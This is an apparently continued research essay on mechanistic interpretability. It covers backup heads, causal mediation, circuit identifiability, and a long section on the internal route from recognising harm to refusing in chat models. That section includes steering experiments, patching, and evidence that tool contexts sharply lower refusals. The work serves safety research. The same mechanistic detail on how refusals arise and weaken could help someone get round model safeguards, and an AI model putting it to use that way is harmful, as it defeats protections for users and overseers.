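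The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Ahmad and colleagues count any unit with a negative slope as a counterweight, which would include a unit that already supports the right answer and supports it more when the signal weakens. The dormant backup in the two-component example also qualifies, because its effect is 1 − A, which falls linearly to zero at the normal value of A. The slope measures interaction because it is the rate at which one component's effect changes with another's value. The experiments also show that this dependence is gradual and already present in the intact model.

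One reason estimates of self-repair vary between studies is that replacing a head's value with its average removes a different amount of signal on each prompt. The average fell outside the range between the two normal values on 8% of prompt pairs for head 9.9 and on 40% for head 9.6.

### Holding the backups still

If backups hide the importance of the main heads, researchers can stop the backups from responding. *Slaying the Hydra* borrows this idea from philosophical work on causation. Suppose two children throw rocks at a bottle, and the first rock to arrive breaks it. The throw that broke the bottle seems to make no difference, because the other rock would have broken it anyway. But if we hold fixed that the other rock never hits, the bottle survives without the throw that broke it, so that throw counts as a cause.

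In a network, this means removing a set of components M while pinning chosen downstream components P at the values they had in the original run. With a for the clean prompt and a′ for the corrupted one, the loss is

Y(a, M(a), P(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), P(a)).

The paper calls the pinned components witnesses, but they are not recanting witnesses. Because researchers rarely know which components to pin, the paper averages over many random choices and calls the result a witness-integrated effect. On the indirect-object task with nothing pinned, the backup heads have a total indirect effect of 0.74, compared with 0.14 for the main copying heads. With pinning, the main heads have the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backup heads.

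Pinning a component stops it from compensating, but also stops it from relaying signals, which changes the routes that the measurement covers. In the harmful run of the example network, removing W lowers the output by 6. If R is pinned at 3, removing W lowers the output by only 4, the same as removing H→W→Y alone. The measurement no longer includes the target route, because R can't pass on the change in W.

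This may be why pinning is less useful in a general search for circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* describes JuntaLearner, a method that learns which sets of heads have the largest joint effect. It starts with large sets, to detect heads that matter only in combination, and then moves to smaller ones. Pinning every downstream head made its circuits worse on all three of the paper's measures for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-1.7B, pinning made them more specific to the task but worse on the other two measures.

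Even without pinning, the gain over scoring heads one at a time was small. On a scale where 1 means that removing a small circuit has the full effect, one fixed configuration per model averaged 0.65, compared with 0.64 for scoring single heads. The clearer advantage was speed on the largest model, where training on the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes instead of 97.

### What to report

The simplest way to handle interaction is to measure the effect in both directions and report both values, which are 2 and 4 for the target route. The difference shows that the route's effect depends on other routes, but not which ones. In the example network, the whole difference comes from H→W→Y and none from H→R→Y. Equal values would not prove independence, because a positive interaction with one route can cancel a negative interaction with another.

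Choosing more similar prompts makes the two numbers agree better, but it can also remove the effect under study. Just swapping the two names moves all four heads that detect the repetition by induction, including the layer 5 head mentioned earlier, out of the top 26. Those heads contribute almost entirely through interaction, so they don't show up in an experiment that suppresses it.

Averaging over contexts gives one number per route. One standard method, the Shapley value, switches the routes on in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. In the example network, this splits each interaction equally between the two routes involved:

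| Route | Effect alone | Share of interaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| H→W→R→Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| H→R→Y | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| H→W→Y | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The averages add up to 7, unlike the separate gains or the separate losses. The target route's average effect is 3, but in actual runs it changes the score by 2 when H→W→Y is inactive and by 4 when H→W→Y is active. Weighting the contexts equally is a rule for sharing credit, not an experimental result, and other weights would give different numbers. An average can also hide a change of sign, as it would for head 11.2, which hurts the answer in the intact model but helps it after the main copying heads are removed.

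A third response is to treat interaction as a finding. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue for this in medicine in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. In their simplified example, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer, but the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. The inflammation therefore causes cancer only while the reflux continues, so the effect is all interaction. Radiation, by contrast, can permanently damage the reproductive organs. This damage causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, so the effect is pure mediation. A doctor would want to know which applies, because stopping the exposure after the damage has occurred helps only in the first case.

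*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* takes the same view of language models, and the heads in GPT-2 small partly support it. Heads with similar roles tend to have interactions of the same sign, but heads with different roles can share a sign too. The heads that detect the repetition and the heads that lower the score of the right name both have positive interactions with the rest of the model, yet their cross-interactions with the attention-steering heads have opposite signs. Researchers could interpret these numbers because Wang and colleagues had already grouped the heads by other means. In a model whose heads haven't been grouped, an interaction shows that a component's effect depends on something else, but finding out what requires further patches.

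A route chosen in advance may need only a few of those patches. Researchers can switch the route on and off, first with one suspected partner active and then with it inactive, while holding everything else at base. In the example network, the four scores for the target route and H→W→Y are 0, 2, 1 and 5, which gives their interaction of 2. With H→R→Y as the partner, the scores are 0, 2, 1 and 3, and the interaction is zero. Testing routes in pairs misses interactions that need three or more routes. The example network has none, but a transformer's nonlinear steps can produce them.

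## The route from recognising harm to refusing

There is good evidence that chat models recognise harm and produce refusals in separate steps, and that recognising harm influences refusing. The experiments so far have not isolated a route between the two. Most measure a correlation, the total effect of a direction, or the effect through a whole component. The experiment that came closest needed only one more run to isolate the route.

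### Two signals at two positions

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. Harm and refusal usually go together, so they looked at the exceptions, which were harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused.

At the last instruction token, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. At the last prompt token, they grouped by whether the model refused. These groupings are correlations. Zhao and colleagues point out that the grouping at the last prompt token would also appear if the model had by then misjudged the harmful instructions it accepted and the harmless ones it refused.

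Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last prompt token. They report that the cosine similarity between the two in Llama2 is about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar value, 0.16, in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

Researchers can infer little from a low cosine about whether one signal causes the other. An attention head multiplies its input by matrices, so it can turn one direction into a perpendicular one. The cosine also depends on where researchers take the directions. When Reblitz-Richardson took both at the instruction token of GPT-OSS, the standardised cosine was 0.977, partly because the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez,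 Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) took both at the last prompt token and found them closely aligned, at 76% to 97% of the highest value its estimates allowed.

The two positions are more informative about the route because a signal at the last instruction token can reach a later position only through attention. Every route from that token to the first word of the answer therefore includes at least one attention head. *HARC* (2026) takes its directions from the same two positions and trains models to couple them.

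### Adding a harm signal

Zhao and colleagues also added the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmless instructions, which made Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3 refuse them. Adding the refusal direction had the same effect, so the researchers needed a test to tell the two directions apart. They appended a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

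For a request about making a cake, the models normally answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than push the model towards refusing, because a push towards refusing would favour "No". The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence about the refusal direction. "No" is both the answer for a harmless request and a typical refusal word, so a push towards refusing would produce it whether or not the model represented the request as harmful. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb also gave "No".

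The quantity here is the total effect of a direction. It covers every route from the changed activations to the answer.

Effects of this kind need a control for the size of the change. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test and found that the harm direction flipped 33% of the replies of Qwen2.5-14B and 23% of those of Llama-3.1-8B. But in a rerun on Llama that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length, the harm direction flipped no replies.

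In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) added more specific signals to Gemma-2-2B. They used three harmless requests that the model answers, about hugging someone, running an experiment with a new bacterium and getting a client to pay. They picked the features from a layer 5 sparse autoencoder with the strongest estimated influence on the refusal direction at layer 15, and added them one at a time to the prompt's tokens.

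The model then refused and gave reasons that matched the feature. With a feature for infectious disease, it would not help with "a potentially dangerous pathogen". With a feature for scams, it refused to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen features moved the refusal direction less. Adding the refusal direction produced vaguer reasons, so the harm features must also have influenced the answer by other routes. Their measured effect is therefore also a total effect that mixes several routes. The three prompts were written by hand to be borderline cases for refusal, so the results don't show how often such features matter on ordinary requests.

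### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) measured the link between harm features and refusal features in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they identified the features that most influenced refusal in each of seven categories of harmful request. They labelled features that appeared in all seven categories as refusal features and the rest as harm features. They then suppressed the harm features and recorded how much the activation of the refusal features fell at the end of the prompt.

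| Model | Fall in refusal features after suppressing harm features | Fall after suppressing random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 19% |

This is the effect of one set of nodes on another through all the paths between them. In the example network, the same measurement on R would combine the effects of the paths H→R and H→W→R.

The random features are a lenient control, even though there were a hundred times as many of them. Yeo and colleagues searched for harm features only among those that already pointed in much the same direction as refusal, so the ones they found were already more likely than random features to affect refusal. A better control would be features that match the refusal direction equally closely but have no connection to harm.

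In a second test, which comes closer to separating the routes, Yeo and colleagues changed the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values. This had little effect on Llama's answers, which suggests that most of the harm features' influence passes through the refusal features. The effect was larger in Gemma, so some of the influence there probably bypasses the refusal features.

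Reblitz-Richardson started from the refusal signal and looked for what changes it. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of matched requests that led to opposite moral judgements. It swapped activations within each pair at the position where the model decides how to respond, and measured the change in two internal readouts, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. It then repeated the swap with only some directions from a set that distinguishes moral from neutral text.

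| Directions swapped | Share of the full effect on moral judgement | Share of the full effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Swapping a single harm direction produced 33% of the full effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a signal of harm and not on wider moral content. The levelling-off supports the conclusion that refusal does not depend on wider moral content, though the overall difference between the two readouts was not statistically clear with 42 pairs. The claim that refusal depends on a signal of harm is stronger than the results support, because about two thirds of the effect on the refusal readout lies outside the harm direction.

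Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, compared with 59% for the harm direction alone, so refusal there seems to draw on broader moral content. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to tell whether the same is true of it. For GPT-OSS the evidence is only correlational. In the other three models, the swaps measure the effect that passes through part of a node, and they measure it on an internal readout rather than on the model's answer. The difference between readout and answer matters for OLMo-3, which refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in one test set.

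### From attention to MLPs

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring an effect along a route. It studies 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each consisting of a base model and the chat model trained from it.

Their first results are correlational. In all 36 models, a simple classifier separated harmful from harmless requests more easily using attention outputs than MLP outputs. To see which components contribute to refusal, they converted the residual stream to token scores before and after each component and recorded the change in a refusal score. In all 18 chat models, MLPs added more than attention to the difference in this score between harmful and harmless requests, mostly in the last layers. This method measures only a component's direct effect on the score, so it understates early components that act through later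 ones. This helps explain why the contributions appear so late.

They then tested the connection with pairs of harmful and harmless requests. On the harmless request, at the last position before the answer, they

1. ran the model normally;
2. ran it with the attention outputs of several middle layers replaced by those from the harmful request;
3. repeated step 2, but restored the MLP outputs of several later layers to their values from step 1.

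If the attention change works through those MLPs, restoring them should undo its effect. The table shows the share of the change in the refusal score that disappeared and the number of refusals in 100 full answers, all with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Share undone | Refusals, normal run | Refusals, attention patched | Refusals, MLPs also restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 11 | 24 | 14 |
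| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 82% | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, restoring later MLPs undid 27% to 83% of the change on separate prompts, while restoring attention outputs at the same layers undid at most 19% and sometimes increased it. This is good evidence that MLPs in general carry the signal onwards. The evidence that the selected MLPs are especially important is weaker. In Gemma, a random set of later MLPs undid 74% of the change, not much less than the selected set's 82%. The gap was much wider in Qwen3-8B, where the random set undid 30% and the selected set 65%.

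The share undone still does not measure the effect along the route. In the example network, let W be the attention outputs and R the MLPs. Patching W on a harmless request raises the score to 5, and restoring R to 0 lowers it to 1, which undoes 4 of the 5, or 80%. But the route from W through R has an effect of only 2, or 40%. The other 2 comes from the interaction between this route and W→Y, which restoring R also removes.

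Weng and colleagues could have separated the two with one more run, by recording the MLP outputs from step 2 and inserting them into a normal run on the harmless request, with the attention outputs at their normal values. This would be a recursive interchange intervention. The start of the route would still be too broad, because the attention outputs of a whole layer carry the topic and wording of the harmful request along with any signal of harm.

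Much of the link between recognising harm and refusing appears to come from training after the base model stage. Weng and colleagues found no general improvement in the classifiers' detection of harm, but the MLPs' contribution to refusal rose in all 18 pairs. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.155 between the chat model's refusal direction and its nearest counterpart in the base model. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that harm directions from late in pretraining have modest effects on the finished chat model, while those from any later stage have much larger effects.

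### A head that starts the process

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for individual attention heads that connect recognition to refusal, both for harmful requests and in political censorship. Frank proposes that a "gate" head in the middle layers starts the process and later "amplifier" heads strengthen it.

The main test swapped one head's output between a sensitive prompt and a matched control, in both directions, for 120 pairs. It measured how likely the model was to produce a fixed continuation that suited the control prompt. The swap into the control run gives the pure indirect effect, and the swap into the sensitive run gives the total indirect effect. Both are percentages of the original difference in likelihood between the two prompts.

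| Model | Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34% | 1.13% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.31% | 3.37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.34% | 8.45% |

The difference between the columns is interaction. It is almost zero in Phi but makes up most of the total in Gemma, so Gemma's head matters mainly in combination with other signals. These effects are small but unlikely to be noise. For Qwen, none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the signs gave a combined result as strong as the observed one. However, this test covered only ten of Qwen's 1,152 heads.

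Frank then disabled the gate head and measured each later head's direct contribution to the output. The contributions fell for five of six later heads in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. Some later heads therefore depend on the gate, either directly or through components in between. Frank didn't measure how much of the gate's effect on the answer passes through those heads, which would have required inserting their changed outputs into an otherwise normal run.

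The Qwen results may also be weak evidence about harm. They come from political prompts, and the model refused only nine of a set of 120 such prompts.

### Different refusals at the same level of harm

A route's effect can depend on the setting. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight models the same harmful requests as ordinary conversation and as tasks to carry out with software tools. Refusal rates were 16 to 84 percentage points lower with tools. Depending on the model and the system prompt, 23% to 88% of the drop appeared as soon as the tools were visible, even when the instructions asked for an answer in prose.

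The models still recognised the requests as harmful. A harm direction taken from the conversations ranked a harmful tool request above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time. Rodríguez and colleagues then compared requests at the same position along this direction. Among the third with the lowest harm readings, refusal was 43 to 98 percentage points less common with tools. They conclude that tools change how models convert recognised harm into refusal without stopping them from recognising it.

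This comparison is correlational because nobody set the harm signal to a chosen value. Equal readings also may not mean equal recognition of harm. Adding tools shifts activations about as much along the harm direction as along random directions, so part of a reading reflects the format. The harm direction also nearly coincides with the refusal direction at the position used, so the reading may already include some of the model's decision. Scoring differed too, since a language model judged the conversations while a program checked for tool calls.

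Even so, the gap is large enough that a single fixed rule is unlikely to link recognising harm to refusing. Experiments should therefore measure this route separately in each setting.

### An experiment that would isolate the route

An experiment on this route can add a harm signal to harmless requests, without weakening a refusal. Suppose the route runs from the harm signal at the last instruction token, through an attention head A and then a late MLP M, both at the last prompt token, and from M directly to the refusal score. Earlier tests on other prompts should determine A and M.

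Each harmless request needs a harmful partner with the same length, format and subject. The harm direction should come from prompts outside these pairs. The experiment takes five runs.

1. Run the model on the harmless request and save the output of every head and MLP.
2. Run it on the harmful request and record how far the activation at the last instruction token lies along the harm direction.
3. Run the harmless request with that one coordinate set to its harmful value. Hold every later head and MLP at its saved output except A, and record what A produces.
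4. Run the harmless request with the harm signal back at its normal value and A set to the recorded output. Hold everything else except M, and record what M produces.
5. Run the harmless request with only M changed, to the output from step 4, and hold everything else. The change in the refusal score is the effect along the route.

Layer normalisation should be recomputed in each run. Using the harmful partner's coordinate keeps the added signal at a size that occurs in practice, which an arbitrary multiple of the direction may not do.

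A further run should repeat step 3 with nothing held fixed. This gives the signal's total effect, which puts the route's effect in proportion.

#### Controls

Harmful and harmless prompts need to match in form as well as subject. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) paired harmful spoken requests with harmless ones on the same subject, but wrote the harmless ones from templates. When they recomputed the refusal direction with naturally worded harmless prompts, its effect on the refusal score at one layer fell from 7.10 to 1.79. About three quarters of the original effect may therefore have come from the difference in form.

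The experiment needs several kinds of comparison:

- random directions of the same length, with a spread like that of the model's real activations;
- a direction that separates two sets of harmless prompts, to check that any familiar contrast wouldn't do the same;
- other heads and MLPs at similar depths in place of A and M;
- the base model, where the route should be much weaker if later training builds it.

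Researchers should also check that the signal is about harm, by adding it to the question that Zhao and colleagues used to separate harm from refusal. One harm direction may not be enough, because they found that harm directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. Testing on categories not used to find the direction would show how far the result extends.

#### First tokens and full answers

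The score in step 5 uses only the first token of the answer, which is convenient and often a good guide to what an unpatched model will do. All 300 refusals that Foo and Lee collected from one model began with "I'm", and none of the compliant answers did. But changing the score may not change the answer. Across four audio models, interventions with similar effects on the score changed between 0% and 75% of the written responses.

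Researchers should therefore also let the model write its full answer after step 5, and have people judge whether it is a refusal without knowing which run produced it. People can do this reliably, as two annotators in Frank's study agreed on 194 of 198 answers. Researchers should also count how often the model refuses the harmless requests in unpatched runs, since the models that Weng and colleagues tested already refused 11% to 29% of such requests with reasoning off.

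The full answers reflect more routes than the score does, because each new token can attend to the changed position and to the words already written. If the change affected the score but not the answers, that would mean the route exists but is too weak to decide the outcome alone. An effect on the answers would show that the route can cause a refusal, though the score better measures the route's strength.

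### Where shortcuts and redundancy would get in the way

The change of position prevents the harm signal from reaching M or the score directly. But once A has written at the final position, its output goes directly to the score and to every later component, as well as to M. Steps 4 and 5 exclude these other routes. Software that freezes attention heads but lets MLPs respond would include some of them again.

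Redundancy is harder to deal with. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the leading head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' measured contribution to the refusal signal, and that it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of what arrives at the decision position. In such a model, any route through one head would probably have a small effect, even if recognising harm fully determined the refusal. Frank saw the same pattern in human-scored answers from Phi-4-mini, where changing the gate head made no clear difference but changing ten heads across several layers made a large one.

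Researchers can expand A and M to groups of components, but they then measure several routes together. If the components in a group are in different layers, the earlier ones also feed into the later ones, and researchers have to specify whether to include those connections.

The model may also hold several copies of the information about harm. Foo and Lee could distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8, but intervening on the direction there had only about one seventieth of the effect it had at layer 16. Later layers may have undone the change, or drawn the information from other tokens or directions. Adding a harm signal in one place leaves the other copies at their harmless values, and some of those may make a refusal less likely. For the request about hugging, Lee, Breck and Arditi found features for greetings and social gestures that, by their estimate, lowered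 the refusal signal.

If a refusal needs several signals at once, testing a single route would make the refusal look independent of that route. Testing for an interaction with a second suspected signal would reveal the dependence. Increasing the intervention's strength in steps would also reveal it, since a threshold could otherwise hide a real effect on the answers.

The effect also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson found that swapping in harmless content had a consistent effect on the refusal readout in earlier layers but none at layer 16, apparently because the response was already determined by then. Swapping in harmful content still had an effect at layer 16. A null result at one layer, or in one direction, is therefore weak evidence that a route is absent.

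Reasoning adds a route from recognising harm to refusing, through the text the model writes. Weng and colleagues found that harm can be read from the model throughout its reasoning, but that the strong push towards refusal appears only when the answer begins. Patching attention at that point hardly affected the answers when reasoning was on. Gemma4-12B's refusals rose from 8 to 9, compared with 14 to 58 with reasoning off. By then the model can read its own reasoning, which may already contain the decision. When Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS inserted reasoning that described a harmless request as harmful, the model refused in all seven cases.

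For these models, researchers can either keep the written reasoning fixed and measure only the routes that bypass it, or add the harm signal before the reasoning starts and let the model write new reasoning. The second approach includes every route through the new text, so a refusal would not show that the signal had travelled through A and M.

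## What a circuit claim can say

An experiment like the one just described would measure one route's effect exactly for the chosen prompts. In many papers, researchers also claim that a particular subset of the model's nodes and edges, called a circuit, carries out a behaviour. This is a stronger claim because several different subsets can fit the same measurements.

### One value for each effect, several circuits

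"Identifiable" means something different for a route's effect than for a circuit. Reruns of a network can make a route's effect identifiable by determining its value. A circuit is identifiable only if the evidence rules out every other candidate circuit, which reruns don't guarantee.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with two parallel routes. An input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1. As in the earlier either-or network, every effect has one exact value. Restoring A alone adds 1 to Y, and removing A alone leaves Y unchanged.

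The four candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, both nodes, and neither. To test a candidate, we set the nodes outside it to 0 and compare the output with the full network's. A alone, B alone, and both together always match, while the empty circuit fails whenever X is 1. Preferring smaller circuits leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie.

Interventions on single nodes can distinguish the circuit with A alone, the circuit with B alone, and the circuit with both. Suppose X is 0 and we set A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone does not include A, so it predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. These are interchange interventions because each node has the value 1 on the source input X = 1.

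If some candidate passes every test, adding tests can only shrink the set of candidates that fit. *Dead Salmons* therefore recommends reporting every candidate that remains instead of picking one arbitrarily. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates in a large model.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers usually judge circuits by three criteria, which Wang and colleagues introduced for their indirect-object circuit.

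- A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model when everything outside it is patched.
- It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same components from the circuit and from the model, and checking that the two still behaved alike.
- It is minimal if it contains nothing redundant.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) measures faithfulness as the average of |s(M) − s(C)|ᵏ, where s(M) and s(C) are the scores of the model and the circuit on the same prompt and k is 1 or 2. A lower result means a more faithful circuit, and the result depends on the values used for the missing edges.

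In the two-route network, A alone is faithful and minimal but incomplete. When X is 1, removing A lowers the circuit's output to 0 but leaves the full network's output at 1. The circuit with both nodes is complete, but whether it is minimal depends on the definition. Shi and colleagues call an edge unnecessary if removing it barely changes the circuit's score, so either route counts as unnecessary. Wang and colleagues keep a component if removing it matters once some other part of the circuit has been removed, so both routes stay. A circuit reported as "minimal" may therefore include backup routes or leave them out.

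Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that their own measure, the average unexplained effect, tests whether a set of routes is sufficient, not whether it is complete. In their example, a majority vote among identical voters decides a behaviour, so any set of routes that contains a majority explains the output perfectly. With five voters, each of the ten possible sets of three has an unexplained effect of zero. The full set of five does too, but a researcher who prefers short explanations would choose a smaller set. They expect something similar in real models when several correlated heuristics feed a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid.

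The remedy that worked for two routes also fails with five voters. Changing one vote never changes the result, so every single route has an effect of exactly zero, whether we switch it on or off. Single-node interventions do rule out the sets of three. When X is 1 and we set one of the three to 0, the circuit has two votes left and fails, while the full network still has four. But the five sets of four voters and the full set all pass every single-node test, so six candidates remain. To tell these apart, we have to change two votes at once. With more voters, we have to change more nodes at once, and the number of interventions grows quickly.

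### Networks small enough to check every circuit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers searched in both of the ways used in practice. First, they listed the sub-networks that compute XOR unaided, then looked for logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found many sub-networks with zero error, and more than one valid set of gates for a given sub-network. In the other search, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that responded to interchange interventions as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and each reached perfect interchange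 intervention accuracy at several places in the network.

Finding one algorithm in several places is weak evidence of a conflict, because a network may pass the same value through two layers in turn, and then both places are correct. It is more serious when two different algorithms both score perfectly, because then interchange interventions, which settled the two-route example, don't always settle which algorithm a network uses. *Dead Salmons* also reports that many of the incompatible circuits remained even after selecting for both faithfulness and minimality. These are toy networks, but a language model has far more candidate circuits, and nobody can list them all.

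### Whether the same search finds the same circuit

In larger models, researchers can at least check whether repeating a search produces the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, checked this for circuits found with gradient-based methods in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used three tasks, which were indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and completing a range of years.

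Researchers drew 100 new datasets from each original dataset by sampling prompts with replacement, and used each new dataset to search for a circuit. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. This gives 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common.

| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Average share of prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
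|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Oddly, resampling changed the circuits more than an entirely new dataset did. This may be because a resampled dataset leaves out about a third of the original prompts and repeats others, so it contains less variety.

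Some of the instability comes from the model and some from the method. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of exactly measured edge effects across prompts was often about half the average effect. With gradient estimates, it was often larger than the average.

The circuit found also depended on the settings. For completing a range of years in the chat version of Llama, one setting gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the model on 19% and 20% of prompts, but they shared only three edges. This is the study's most direct evidence that faithfulness doesn't determine a unique circuit in a real language model.

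The indirect-object results for the same model are harder to interpret because those circuits, which had 3 to 12 edges, disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. If a search fails to find a working circuit, its instability is weak evidence about whether a working circuit would be unique.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-uniqueness, because noise and small samples can also make a search unstable. A stable result can also be non-unique: in the two-route network, a search that always broke ties in favour of A would return the same circuit every time, even though B would do the job just as well. Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as a provisional minimum for calling a circuit stable. A circuit could fall below that minimum and still have a stable core, since the measure gives trivial and vital edges equal weight.

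### Tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier papers. Two came from the Tracr compiler, and researchers had found the other four in trained models.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to have the higher score on a random prompt. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's score is statistically independent of the original model's score. The minimality test compares the effect of removing each edge in the circuit with the effect of removing edges from random paths added to the circuit.

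| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a range of years, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit that always scored very slightly lower than the model would fail the equivalence test, because the test counts how often the circuit does worse and ignores by how much. Failing therefore doesn't show that the gap is large. Passing can be weak evidence, because a pass on the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no departure from that property. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real departures.

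More lenient tests compared the circuits with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so they had clearly captured something. But they also contained many unnecessary edges, since removing about half the edges from the circuit for ranges of years, or a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, hardly changed their faithfulness.

For both GPT-2 tasks, removing the circuit by patching its edges from the second prompt did more damage than patching every edge in the model. This did not happen when the experimenters set the edges to zero instead. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to evaluate it.

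### Stating the assumptions

Three proposals from 2026 would change what papers report. One of them, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), borrows a custom from economics. A paper's abstract would state whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, what kind of evidence supports it. The main text would number the assumptions, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible counterexample for each important one, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

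For the indirect-object circuit, one such assumption is that the circuit contains every route the model uses for the task. This was testable, and listing it would have led researchers to test it sooner. The later finding that heads outside the circuit also affect the answer counts against the assumption.

Lin and Liu overgeneralize when they treat completeness as an assumption of all activation patching. A patch has the same effect whether or not the researcher has found the other routes. Completeness matters once the researcher claims that a circuit accounts for the whole behaviour.

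Their evidence that papers rarely disclose these assumptions is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. None of the ten papers they examined closely had a section on the assumptions, but they chose those papers by hand and one person did the coding. They report the same result for another 30 papers, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could hardly appear.

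Lin and Liu consider three objections. The first is that people who see interpretability as engineering may not care about causal assumptions. Lin and Liu reply that their rule applies only to papers that use causal language. The second is that formal rules may be premature for a young field, but the proposal doesn't prescribe any particular causal framework. The third, which they answer least well, is that authors will paste in boilerplate. They suggest that reviewers should distinguish it from real assumptions, but reviewers may not have the time or inclination.

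### Matching words to evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three levels (associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals) and want the wording of each claim to match the level of its evidence. By that standard, a patch that changes the output doesn't show that the behaviour requires the patched components, or that no other components could produce it.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About 54% of the claims used language that could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provides. The figure falls to 47% if one allows conventional phrases such as "the circuit", which may just name the circuit a paper found. A language model did the main coding and seven models repeated it, with moderate agreement. The coding rules ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted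 the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues stress that the result concerns wording, not whether the findings are true.

A ladder of evidence is useful for checking the verbs in a claim, but it fits circuits imperfectly. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual level, which researchers can reach in a network by rerunning the same prompt. Reaching that level does not establish that a circuit is unique. We can compute every counterfactual in the two-route network, but we still can't identify a single circuit until someone specifies which interventions a circuit must reproduce.

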